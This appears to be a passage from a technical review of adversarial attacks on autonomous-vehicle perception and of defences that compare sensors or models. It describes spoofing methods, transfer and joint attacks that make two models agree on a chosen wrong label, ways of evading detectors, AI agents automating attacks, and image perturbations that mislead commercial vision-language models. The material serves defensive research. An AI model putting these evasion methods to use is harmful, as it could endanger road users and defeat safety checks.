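Cao, Wang and colleagues suggest adding radar or sensors at other positions, but they tested neither and note that a change of shape may also affect radar. A cruder comparison might work better, because the cone still returns laser pulses and only the learned model fails to recognise it as an obstacle. A rule that flags any cluster of points standing above the road would find the cone without identifying it, but the car would also brake for harmless debris.

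### Three sensors, and light with heat

In *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to camera, LiDAR and radar. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, the object combines a smooth metal surface that deflects radar waves, a colour patch for the camera and reflective properties that interfere with LiDAR. Two small objects of this type continuously hid another vehicle from the perception system of a real test vehicle.

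This result makes it less likely that adding a third sensor would solve the problem, but the attacker has to put the objects in specific places and at specific angles. Deflection also only redirects the radar energy, so a roadside radar or a second vehicle might receive the echo that the first vehicle misses. Another viewpoint is therefore a plausible further check.

Other researchers have tried to hide people from pairs of visible-light and infrared cameras. Both cameras can record the outline of a patch, so Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, optimised the outline, using the scores of both detectors so that the patch would not fool only one of them. It succeeded 73 per cent of the time in one evaluation and 69 per cent in another, and they also tested it physically at various distances, angles and postures. Later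 that year, *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) still described the robustness of such patches as an unsolved problem.

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) describes tests of the garment mentioned at the start of this report, which has separate visible and thermal patterns. Volunteers in groups of two to four wore it in front of a phone camera and a thermal camera. It evaded detectors that combine visible and thermal images in several ways, across different scenes, angles and distances. The tests also included ordinary clothes, clothes with random patterns and an earlier patch, which helps to separate the effect of the design from the effect of unusual fabric. The 5,220 image pairs came from 116 videos, at one pair per second. Neighbouring pairs are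 much alike, so the evidence is closer to 116 trials than to 5,220.

For either attack, the attacker must be able to calculate how detectors respond in both bands, but doesn't need to time the attack or know where the cameras are. A LiDAR or radar would be a useful third channel, because a pattern of colour and heat doesn't hide the wearer's body from a sensor that measures distance.

### Two coordinated spoofers

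In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Shahriar Rahman Khan and Raiful Hasan of Kent State University propose an attack that creates a false object in the camera and LiDAR separately. The attacker projects an infrared pattern for the camera and injects matching points into the LiDAR data. He doesn't need to know the perception models' parameters, but he needs a line of sight to the vehicle and an estimate of how its camera and LiDAR are positioned relative to each other, so that the two false signals line up.

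Khan and Hasan edited recorded sensor data instead of building spoofing hardware. In each of 400 scenes from KITTI, they pasted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR scan, 20 to 40 m ahead. They counted a success if the detector reported an object of the right class at the intended place with a confidence above 0.5. It did so for 176 of 200 false cars and 166 of 200 false pedestrians, an overall rate of 85.5 per cent with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

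It is much less clear what the figure measures. The detector was built on PointPillars, a network that Lang, Vora and colleagues (2018) designed to use LiDAR alone, without a camera. PointPillars describes each point by nine numbers derived from the point's position and the strength of its reflection.

*Cross-Modal Phantom* describes a pipeline that attaches image features to each LiDAR point before PointPillars processes it. But it doesn't identify the network that supplied those features in the experiment, or explain how PointPillars was adapted to accept them. One of its illustrations attributes a false pedestrian to the injected LiDAR points alone. The survey by Khan and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. It lists PointPillars among algorithms that process LiDAR data, but calls it a fusion model in a similar demonstration. If the experiment used a standard PointPillars network, the network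 would have ignored the edited images, and the 85.5 per cent would be a success rate for LiDAR spoofing.

Khan and Hasan could have tested whether agreement with the camera mattered by injecting the same LiDAR points without editing the images. If the detector had then accepted only 5 per cent of the false objects, agreement would clearly have mattered, whereas if it had still accepted about 85 per cent, the camera would have been irrelevant. They report no such control, nor one with only the images edited, nor one with the picture and the points in different places. The result therefore does not show that false agreement between sensors defeated a fused system.

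The false objects may also have been unusually easy to detect. When Lang and colleagues trained PointPillars, they copied the points of 15 real cars into each training scene and taught the network to detect them. Khan and Hasan created their false cars in nearly the same way, using objects from KITTI's training scenes. If their network was pre-trained by Lang and colleagues' method, it had learned to detect pasted cars and may have been trained on some of the same objects. This doesn't fully explain the result, since Lang and colleagues pasted in no pedestrians and the false pedestrians were detected almost as often. It is another reason to compare the detection rate for false objects with the rate for genuine objects at the same distances, which Khan and Hasan also don't report.

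The attack would be harder to carry out physically than in simulation. Khan and colleagues note that car cameras filter out most infrared light, that sunlight and distance weaken the projected pattern, and that too strong a beam can saturate the camera and lower the model's confidence. They estimate that the two false signals must occur within about 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. If the victim vehicle is turning at 10 degrees per second, a 50-millisecond delay shifts the false object's direction by half a degree. At a distance of 30 m, this moves the object 26 cm to the side, almost half the width of a pedestrian.

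Several further comparisons could expose the attack. The simulation added false points without removing the real ones behind them, so laser pulses would seem to pass through the object. CARLO checks for this, but Hallyburton and colleagues found it ineffective against false objects at 30 m, where too few pulses cross the object. Two cameras at different positions could measure the distance to the infrared pattern and show that it lies flat on the road. Radar could check whether an object is there and how fast it moves. The attacker would also have to keep both signals aligned as the victim approaches, and the experiment tested only single scenes.

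### What the second sensor adds to the attacker's cost

None of these studies measured how much money or how many failed attempts an attack takes, but they do show which attackers a second sensor stops. It stops most of those who ignore it, whose attacks succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against three fusion programs. An attacker who knows about the second sensor can get around it with the same LiDAR spoofer, without falsifying the camera's data, if a real car is in the right place. But he can no longer put a convincing false car on an empty road.

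Hiding an object from both sensors takes more preparation and probably access to similar models. The attacker does much of this work only once and can then print more copies. Using two coordinated spoofers would take the most effort, because the attacker has to know the sensors' relative positions and keep both devices aimed and synchronised. Khan and Hasan did not demonstrate such an attack physically, and Zhou and colleagues left simultaneous attacks on camera and radar for later work.

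The lack of physical demonstrations is only weak evidence that such attacks are impractical. Khan and colleagues found real-world tests in just 15 of their 48 studies, and explain that such tests require closed tracks, safety drivers and expensive instrumented cars. A well-funded attacker might have fewer constraints. The evidence suggests that a second sensor is a substantial obstacle to improvised attacks but a modest one to planned attacks, especially if the check compares only an object's direction or presence.

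### Real objects that mislead

A shop dummy at the roadside can also make several sensors indicate a pedestrian who isn't there, even though their data are accurate. The camera records a human shape, and the LiDAR correctly measures a solid object of human size. A cross-sensor check can therefore work perfectly and still accept the dummy. Khan and colleagues put ordinary objects such as cardboard, traffic signs and rooftop cargo in a separate class from objects designed to exploit a model.

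A picture of a pedestrian printed on cardboard is easier to reject if the check compares shape, since LiDAR at close range can show that the picture is flat. If the check only tests whether an object is at that position, the picture passes. A thermal camera might reveal that the dummy has no body heat, but a heated dummy would pass that test too. The car should avoid hitting either object, but its prediction that the object might step into the road would be wrong.

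## Comparing two learned models on the same input

A second learned model uses the same camera image as the first, so it can check what a road sign says, which a LiDAR cannot. The simplest such check runs both models on every image and raises an alarm when their labels differ.

If an attacker alters a stop sign so that the main model labels it a speed limit of 30 but the second model still labels it "stop", the labels differ and the system raises an alarm. It also raises an alarm if the attack makes the second model output "give way". The attack passes only if both models output the same wrong label. The transfer rate counts every case in which the second model is wrong, so it is an upper limit on the share of attacks that pass.

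The check also rejects genuine images whenever one of the models makes an ordinary mistake. Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021), in *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, call the rule "absolute consensus" and warn that it typically marks many clean images as adversarial. The two models can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so the false blanking rate can't exceed the sum of their error rates. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 possible labels, the paper's two best models are right 85.4 and 85.3 per cent of the time, which gives a limit of 29.3 per cent. The real rate is probably well below that, because a difficult photograph tends to mislead both models. On CIFAR-10, which has small images and ten labels, the accuracies are 99.1 and 98.7 per cent and the limit is 2.2 per cent. A disagreement alarm therefore rejects few genuine images only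 where both models already do the task very well.

### Transfer between architectures

The second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Mahmood and colleagues tested whether a difference in architecture is enough to achieve this. A convolutional network scans the image with small filters, so it combines neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only in later layers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and can relate any patch to any other from the first layer.

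For each pair of models, Mahmood and colleagues took 1,000 images that both classified correctly, attacked one model and counted how often the other also misclassified the altered images. They tried three attacks and recorded the highest of the three rates. On ImageNet, the pixel budget ε was about 16.

Adversarial examples made against ViT-L-16 (512), a large transformer, fooled the convolutional network BiT-152x4 only 26.3 per cent of the time, and examples made against BiT-152x4 fooled the transformer 13.5 per cent of the time. Models of the same family generally shared far more weaknesses. Examples made against ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, fooled the larger ResNet-152 in 86.7 per cent of cases. But for two BiT networks of different sizes, examples made against one fooled the other only 25 to 28 per cent of the time.

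The two strongest attacks fooled the model they were made against almost every time. If the transformer is the main model and BiT-152x4 checks it, the alarm therefore catches at least 73.7 per cent of attacks aimed only at the main model. With the roles reversed, it catches at least 86.5 per cent.

These figures no longer describe what an attacker can do. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran more than a hundred transfer attacks under the same conditions, most of them with ResNet-50 as the substitute model and a budget of 16. One was the momentum attack, which Mahmood and colleagues had also used. It keeps a running average of past gradients to make the search less sensitive to quirks of the substitute. The table compares the momentum attack with the two best recent results.

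| Model that the attacker has not seen | Momentum attack, any wrong label | OPS, any wrong label | L2T, one chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 57.9% | 98.8% | 80.5% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 37.4% | 98.7% | 79.4% |
| ViT (transformer) | 14.5% | 90.6% | 41.5% |
| Swin (transformer) | 28.1% | 96.3% | 84.3% |

OPS and L2T both compute the gradient on many transformed versions of the image. A perturbation that still works after these transformations depends less on the details of one model. L2T also learns which combinations of transformations work best.

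The first two columns use the same substitute, victims and pixel budget, so the rise from 14.5 to 90.6 per cent comes entirely from a better attack. Low transfer between a convolutional network and a transformer was largely due to the weakness of the older attacks. Wang and colleagues did not test BiT-152x4 or the 512-pixel transformer, so their results cannot simply replace the 26.3 and 13.5 per cent, but relying on those older figures would be unwise.

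The last column matters most for a disagreement alarm. L2T made ResNet-50 output the chosen label for every image. If ResNet-50 were the main channel and ViT the second, the alarm would miss 41.5 per cent of the attacks because both models would output the same wrong label, even though the attacker had never seen the second model. With Swin as the second model, the alarm would miss 84.3 per cent.

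Other recent measurements also show that the model's family matters, but the rates vary widely. In a study of medical images, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), adversarial examples transferred between transformers 91.1 to 93.4 per cent of the time and between convolutional networks 72 to 82.4 per cent. In *NAT* (2025), an attack built on a convolutional network fooled 16 other convolutional models 84.0 per cent of the time on average, but seven transformers only 25.0 per cent. The rate for transformers rose to 53.5 per cent when the attacker could make 40 attempts. A disagreement alarm would have gone off for most of the attempts that fooled only the main model.

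Patches also transfer between architectures. In *Vision Transformers* (2025), patches designed against convolutional object detectors fooled transformers that classify images. The experiments did not compare these patches with random noise patches, so some of the effect may come from covering part of the picture rather than from the patch's design.

### A hardened second model

A designer might instead choose a second model that is hard to fool by itself. The usual way to build one is adversarial training, which repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct label for each altered image. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained 36 architectures this way and compared them with ordinary versions. It made adversarial examples on small models and tested them on larger ones, using 2,000 images and a pixel budget of 16. The table gives the larger models'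 accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Attacker's substitute model | Hardened victim | Ordinary victim |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Hardened | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Hardening helps against an attacker who uses an ordinary substitute model. But if the attacker hardens the substitute too, the accuracy of the hardened victims falls from 48 to 13 per cent, below that of the ordinary victims. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training makes different models rely on similar features, which gives them a shared weakness. Two hardened models could therefore be a worse pair for a disagreement alarm than one hardened and one ordinary model. This is a guess, because the experiment measured accuracy and not whether the models made the same mistake.

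### Attacking both models at once

An attacker who has the parameters of both models doesn't need to rely on transfer. Mahmood and colleagues built an attack for a pair consisting of a transformer and a convolutional network. At each step it adds the gradients of the two models' errors:

$$G = \alpha_1 \frac{\partial L_1}{\partial x} + \alpha_2\, \varphi \odot \frac{\partial L_2}{\partial x}.$$

Here $L_1$ is the convolutional network's error and $L_2$ is the transformer's. The weights $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ let the attacker put more effort into the model that is harder to fool. The map $\varphi$ records which parts of the image the transformer relies on, and the attack multiplies the gradient by this map pixel by pixel ($\odot$). The attack then changes every pixel slightly in the direction given by the sign of $G$, and repeats.

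Mahmood and colleagues tested the joint attack on a system that picks one of its two models at random for each image. An attack on the transformer alone would fool such a system about 63 per cent of the time, the average of its success rates against the two models (100 and 26.3 per cent). The joint attack fooled it 91.8 per cent of the time on ImageNet.

A system that picks at random is not a disagreement alarm, but the result sets limits on how often the attack fooled both models. Let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of images that fool the first and the second model. A random pick gives

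$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 0.918, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a + b = 1.836.$$

The share that fools at least one model can't exceed 1. It equals $a + b$ minus the share that fools both, so

$$\text{share that fools both} \;\geq\; a + b - 1 = 2(0.918) - 1 \approx 0.84.$$

The share also can't exceed 0.918, because an image that fools both models fools whichever one the system picks. The joint attack therefore fooled both models on between 84 and 92 per cent of the images. On CIFAR-10, where the pixel budget was half as large, the attack succeeded 74.0 per cent of the time, and the same calculation puts the share that fooled both models at 48 per cent or more.

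Adding more models of the same kind doesn't help much. Wang and colleagues report a simple joint attack on four convolutional networks that fooled them 99.4, 100.0, 99.9 and 99.5 per cent of the time. The attack must have fooled all four at once on at least 98.8 per cent of images, because the failure rates add up to only 1.2 per cent. The same examples also transferred better than those made against ResNet-50 alone, raising the momentum attack's success against the unseen ViT from 14.5 to 32.2 per cent.

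However, these attacks only push each model away from the correct label. A picture of a dog might become a wolf for one model and a fox for the other, and a disagreement alarm would catch it. The 84 per cent is therefore not the share of attacks that would pass such an alarm. To pass, the attacker picks a wrong label $t$ in advance and looks for an image within the pixel budget that minimises

$$\alpha_1 L_1(x', t) + \alpha_2 L_2(x', t),$$

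where each term is now that model's error if $t$ were the right answer. If both terms become small enough, both models output $t$ and the alarm has no difference to detect.

Mahmood and colleagues did not test this version. It is harder for the attacker, because both models must output the same wrong label rather than any wrong label. But with L2T, ResNet-50 and Swin agreed on a chosen label 84.3 per cent of the time, even though the attack had no access to Swin. An attacker who can also compute Swin's gradients should do at least as well.

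An attacker without the parameters of either model is less successful. Mahmood and colleagues gave one such attacker 10,000 queries per image. Choosing a model at random from the pair raised the share of images classified correctly by 66.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 32.1 points on ImageNet, compared with using a single model. Another attacker had all the training data and trained a substitute on the pair's outputs. The pair still classified 57 per cent of that attacker's CIFAR-10 images correctly, 26 points more than a single model. Some of the gain against repeated queries probably comes from the random choice, which can produce different outputs for the same image. A disagreement alarm always gives the same result for the same image, so it might protect less well. The experiments also predate OPS and L2T.

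### An object detector checked by a segmentation model

In a driving scene, the two models can also do slightly different jobs. An object detector draws a box around each object, whereas an instance segmentation model marks the pixels that belong to it. Many vehicles already run both, so comparing their outputs adds little computation. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) tested this comparison on 30 pairs, formed from six detectors and five segmentation models.

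Their check matches two objects if the labels are the same and the outlines overlap by more than a set amount, for example one half. Let $M$ be the number of matches, $N_{\text{det}}$ the number of objects that the detector reports and $N_{\text{seg}}$ the number that the segmentation model reports. Each model has its own score,

$$C_{\text{det}} = \frac{M}{N_{\text{det}}}, \qquad C_{\text{seg}} = \frac{M}{N_{\text{seg}}},$$

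and the consistency score is their harmonic mean:

$$C = \frac{2\,C_{\text{det}}\,C_{\text{seg}}}{C_{\text{det}} + C_{\text{seg}}} = \frac{2M}{N_{\text{det}} + N_{\text{seg}}}.$$

The second form shows that $C$ is the share of all reported objects that have a match in the other model's list. The system raises an alarm when $C$ falls below a threshold.

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from BDD100k, a public collection of driving scenes, with a pixel budget of 16. For one pair of models, they give the average consistency score together with each model's mAP, here in per cent:

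| Images | Detector mAP | Segmentation mAP | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Attack on the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Attack on the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Joint attack on both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Adaptive attack on both | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The joint attack maximises the sum of both models' errors. It ruins both outputs, but the models report different false objects, so two thirds of the objects still lack a partner. The adaptive attack also rewards agreement. It maximises

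$$\beta\,L_{\text{con}} + (1-\beta)(L_{\text{det}} + L_{\text{seg}}),$$

where $L_{\text{con}}$ measures how similar the two models' candidate objects are, and $\beta$ sets how much the attacker cares about agreement compared with damage.

Chen and colleagues measure how well the score separates clean from attacked images using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen clean image has a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen attacked one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When the attack targeted only one of the two models, every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. Under the adaptive attack with $\beta = 0.995$, the strongest setting reported, the AUC was still 0.95.

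A system that processes many images a second needs a low false-blanking rate, and at such a rate a detector with an AUC of 0.95 can miss many attacks. If the scores of clean and attacked images followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that blanked 1 per cent of clean images would catch only half of the attacks. With an AUC of 0.999, the detector would catch about 98 per cent at the same false-blanking rate.

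### Why similar models made the best pairs

Chen and colleagues found that the pairs that reached 0.999 had similar designs and the same type of backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image. This is surprising because one would expect very different models to work best together, since an attack on one would leave the other intact. An attack on a detector with a ResNet-50 backbone cut the mAP of a segmentation model with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5, but cut that of a segmentation model with a transformer backbone only from 21.0 to 9.4.

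Similar models do well partly because they find nearly the same objects in clean images, so their normal score is high and a drop is easy to see. Under attack, the perturbation fools both of them, but the false objects they report differ in number, size and type. Their lists then have almost nothing in common, and the score can fall to nearly zero. In a dissimilar pair, the second model still finds many of the real objects, and some of these probably remain in the attacked detector's list too, which keeps the score up. Dissimilar models also disagree more on clean images, especially if one of them is inaccurate.

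This advantage depends on what the attacker wants. All the digital attacks in the study are designed either to cause as many errors as possible or to cause errors while keeping the two models in agreement. None is designed to make both models report one chosen false object and leave the rest of the scene alone, which is probably what an attacker who wants a car to brake would do.

Judging by the formula, such an attack would be hard to notice. Suppose each model reports ten objects in a clean image and nine of them match, so that $C = 18/20 = 0.90$. If the attacker adds the same false pedestrian to both lists, ten objects match and the score rises slightly, to $20/22 \approx 0.91$. If he adds it only to the detector's list, the score falls only to $18/21 \approx 0.86$. Chen and colleagues note that even a threshold of 0.75 would cause false alarms, so neither attack would normally trigger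 the check.

A designer could raise an alarm for every unmatched object instead of scoring the whole image. That would catch the pedestrian that only the detector reports, but a clean score of 0.91 means that about one reported object in eleven has no match even without an attack. The same problem arises with traffic cones that only the camera detects. The alarm would still miss the pedestrian that both models report.

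To create that pedestrian, the attacker would choose a list of objects for both models to report and minimise both models' errors against that list. He would not need a separate term for agreement, because two models that match the same list also match each other. Similar models might make this easier, since changes that affect one tend to affect the other. If so, the pairs that did best against indiscriminate damage could do worst against a chosen false object. An experiment with the same models and images could settle this.

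In a physical test, Chen and colleagues printed a stop sign with a pattern designed to hide it from the detector and drove towards it from 50 m away. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 m, but the segmentation model still found it, and the system recorded an alarm. A single missing object can lower the score a lot when few others are in view. The pattern targeted only the detector, so the test shows that the check works outside a simulation but not that it withstands an attacker who targets both models.

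### Earlier detectors and the attacks that defeated them

In 2017, Xu, Evans and Qi proposed a check based on disagreement, called feature squeezing. It runs one model on the original image and on simplified copies, such as blurred versions or versions with fewer colours. Simplification should barely affect a genuine image but may destroy a delicate perturbation, so the system raises an alarm if the model's probabilities differ too much between the versions. The same year, He, Wei and colleagues designed attacks that took the simplification into account and got past the check with small changes to the image. They also found that combining several weak detectors didn't make a strong one.

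Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten of the detectors that they examined in 2017. Three of these used a second neural network, trained to tell adversarial examples from natural images. It did a different job from the main model, but the attacker's task was the same: to satisfy two networks with one image. The single function into which they merged one of these detectors and its classifier uses the classifier's score $Z_F(x)_i$ for each of $N$ ordinary labels and the detector's score $Z_D(x)$, which is positive when the detector judges the image to be adversarial:

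$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \;\text{ for } i \leq N, \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j.$$

The extra label $N+1$ has the highest score when $Z_D$ is positive, and one of the ordinary labels does when it is negative. Therefore, if $G$ assigns an image the ordinary label the attacker chose, the image fools the classifier and passes the detector.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, two of the second networks caught about 98 per cent of attacks made without knowledge of them. Attacks designed to evade these two networks always succeeded, and the average change to the image grew only from 2.05 to 2.26 for one network and 2.31 for the other. The third network took its input from the main model's inner layers and was tested on CIFAR-10. Evading it required a 34 per cent larger change, but people still could not see a difference.

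The attack also succeeded without access to the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner gave half of the training data to the attacker and the other half to the defender. The attacker trained a separate protected model, generated adversarial inputs against it and used them on the defender's model. This worked 98 per cent of the time, with changes to the inputs only 4 per cent larger than against an unprotected model.

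One of the ten detectors came close to comparing many models. It ran the same network 30 times with randomly chosen parts switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it with a combined function like $G$, and it still detected 60 per cent of the attempts. They then changed the quantity that the attack minimised, and the defence failed. If they had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have seemed fairly robust. The same caution applies to the AUC of 0.95 in the study by Chen and colleagues, which comes from one way of measuring agreement and one way of combining it with damage, because another attacker might find a better way to do either.

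### Attacks designed by AI agents

Designing an adaptive attack used to take an expert's time, which protected some systems that were not worth the effort. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of this work AI agents can do. An agent receives a defence's description and code, and has to produce images that defeat it. The strongest combination of agents broke 37 per cent of the defences taken from real research code and 87 per cent of a second group, which experts had rewritten as clear teaching exercises.

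In an earlier version of the benchmark, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe searching ten years of research papers and choosing 211 defences that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code no longer ran, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. These include models trained to resist attacks, programs that clean the image first, and detectors, so the 37 per cent is not a success rate against disagreement alarms. The difference between 37 and 87 per cent also suggests that untidy code stopped the agents more often than strong defences did.

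The scores rose quickly, from 21 per cent of the real defences broken by the best single agent in the earlier version to 30 per cent broken by an agent based on Claude Opus 4 by itself in the final version. Those models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so 37 per cent is best read as a minimum for what an attacker could now automate.

Agents can also invent new attack methods. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than 30 existing methods. These attacks alter text rather than images, but finding a better quantity to minimise is also the hard part of attacking a pair of vision models. A designer should therefore assume that an attacker who obtains both models can also get a custom attack on them with little effort.

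### How different a second model can be

The models discussed so far all learned from similar photographs with similar methods. A more unusual second model might share fewer weaknesses, but even human vision, an extreme case, shares some. In 2018, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues found that adversarial examples that transfer well between computer models also influence people who see the image only briefly. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues showed people pairs of altered images and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the image that the attack had pushed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than 2.

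The effect on people is small. Someone forced to choose which of two vase pictures looks more like a cat may lean slightly towards one, but still sees a vase, so a human checker would almost always catch the attack. The experiments do show that some of these perturbations contain patterns that are meaningful to human vision, which is very different from a neural network. If neural networks and people respond to some of the same patterns, two neural networks are unlikely to be fully independent, however different their designs.

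A vision-language model is a more practical candidate. It takes an image and a question in ordinary language and generates a text answer, so a system could use it to read a sign and compare the result with the main model's label. Its training data covers a far wider range of images than a traffic-sign classifier's, and it can use context. For example, it might flag a speed limit of 100 outside a school as implausible. However, it is usually much slower than an object detector, so a car could probably run it only on selected objects.

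A vision-language model can be less different from the main model than it looks. It typically encodes the image with a vision transformer, and its language part works from that encoding. If an attack makes the transformer encode a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the language part has little basis for a correct answer. If the main model is also a transformer, an attack on one may also fool the other, because attacks transfer between transformers at high rates. If the two models share a pretrained encoder, a single attack on that encoder could fool both.

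Attacks on commercial vision-language models suggest that this is a real risk. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports that perturbations computed on publicly available image encoders made OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 describe a picture of the attacker's choice instead of the one they received. The attack succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, without access to those models' parameters. Newer models may resist it better. The result is still worse for a disagreement alarm than an ordinary transfer rate, because the attacker chose the false content and could choose the same content for the main model, so that the two models would agree.

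Text in an image can also mislead vision-language models, a weakness that a simple classifier need not have. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, classified the apple as an iPod. An attacker could mislead a checker of this type with a few words on a sticker, without any calculation. The sticker alone would probably not fool a traffic-sign classifier that has never learned to read, so the two models would disagree and the system would raise an alarm about a genuine sign. The attacker could then use the check to make the system discard correct information, much as a jammer can trigger blanking on purpose.

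## Why detecting adversarial examples is nearly as hard as classifying them

Detecting adversarial examples is only slightly easier than classifying them correctly, although the gap seems larger. A robust classifier has to label a stop sign correctly however an attacker alters the image, while a pair of models only has to disagree about it. Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector that withstands every change of size ε can be used to build a classifier that withstands every change of size ε/2. This classifier may take impossibly long to run, but it needs no more training data than the detector.

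### Robustness with and without rejection

Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also output ⊥ to reject an input. A disagreement alarm fits this definition because it outputs a label when its two models agree and ⊥ when they differ.

Let $x$ be a genuine input with correct label $y$, and let $\hat x$ be an altered version. The distance $d(x,\hat x)$ can be any metric, such as the largest change to a single pixel. All metrics obey the triangle inequality, which means that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. For an ordinary classifier $f$, the robust risk is the share of genuine inputs for which some change within the budget causes an error:

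$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\leq\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat x)\neq y\}\right].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over genuine inputs. A detector may also reject altered inputs, so its robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\leq\varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x)\neq y \ \text{ or } \ f(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\right].$$

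A detector therefore fails on an input if it rejects or mislabels the genuine version, or if it accepts and mislabels any altered version. Because false blanking counts as a failure, a detector can't score well by rejecting everything. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust risk.

### From a detector to a classifier

Suppose a detector has a robust risk with detection of β at budget ε. The new classifier runs this detector on its input $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the classifier outputs the detector's label. Otherwise, it searches all inputs within ε/2 of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that input. If there is none, it guesses a label.

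To see why this works, take a genuine input $x$ on which the detector succeeds, and let an attacker move it by at most ε/2 to $\hat x$. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, the label is correct, because $\hat x$ is within ε of $x$. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the search always finds something, since $x$ itself is within ε/2 and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different accepted input $x'$ instead, but by the triangle inequality

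$$d(x,x') \leq d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon.$$

The detector never accepts a wrong label within ε of $x$, so the label of $x'$ is also correct. The classifier therefore succeeds wherever the detector does, so its robust risk at ε/2 is at most β.

For example, suppose each input is a single number. Genuine inputs are 0 for class A and 10 for class B, and the detector accepts anything within 1 of either and rejects the rest. It is robust to ε = 8, because an attacker who starts at 0 can reach 8 but needs to reach 9 to get the label B. Now suppose the attacker moves an input from 0 to 4. The detector rejects it, so the classifier searches within a distance of 4, from 0 to 8. The only accepted inputs in that range are those from 0 to 1, which have the correct label, A. A search radius of 8 would also have found inputs labelled B.

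Error-correcting codes work the same way. A code that sends every bit three times has two valid words, 000 and 111. If noise flips two bits of 000, the receiver gets an invalid word such as 011, so the code can detect two errors. But it can correct only one, because the receiver corrects errors by choosing the nearest valid word, which for 011 is 111 instead of 000.

The search is easy on a number line but not for images. A small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each can change by up to four steps in either direction, there are up to $9^{3072}$ candidates, or about $10^{2931}$. A program could follow gradients instead of trying them all, but it might miss the accepted input that the proof relies on.

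Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust to ε. The detector accepts the classifier's label for an input only if every input within ε/2 gets the same label. In the example, a classifier with its boundary at 5 is robust to 4, and the resulting detector rejects everything between 1 and 9, as the original one did. However, such a detector also rejects genuine inputs too close to a boundary, including many that the classifier labels correctly.

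### Fourteen published detectors

The theorem can be used to check whether a detector's published results are plausible. If they imply a classifier far better than any researchers have built, then either the detector's developers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in classification or the results are wrong. Tramèr applied this test to 14 detectors. He estimated each one's robust risk cautiously, by adding its false alarm rate, miss rate and ordinary error rate.

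For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 20, 19 and 5 per cent, which leaves a robust accuracy of at least 56 per cent against changes of Euclidean length 4. The implied classifier would have the same accuracy against changes of length 2, where the best classifier Tramèr knew of reached only 10 per cent. Twelve of the 14 detectors, including feature squeezing, implied classifiers beyond the state of the art. Another of the twelve supposedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit.

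These results arose mainly because most developers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones. Stronger attacks later defeated several of the 14 detectors.

The test does not prove that a detector is weak, because the implied classifier could be as robust as the results suggest but too slow to run. Tramèr doubts that extra computing time would help much. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already produces models that classify all their training images correctly under attack and still fail on new ones, which suggests that the models need more training data.

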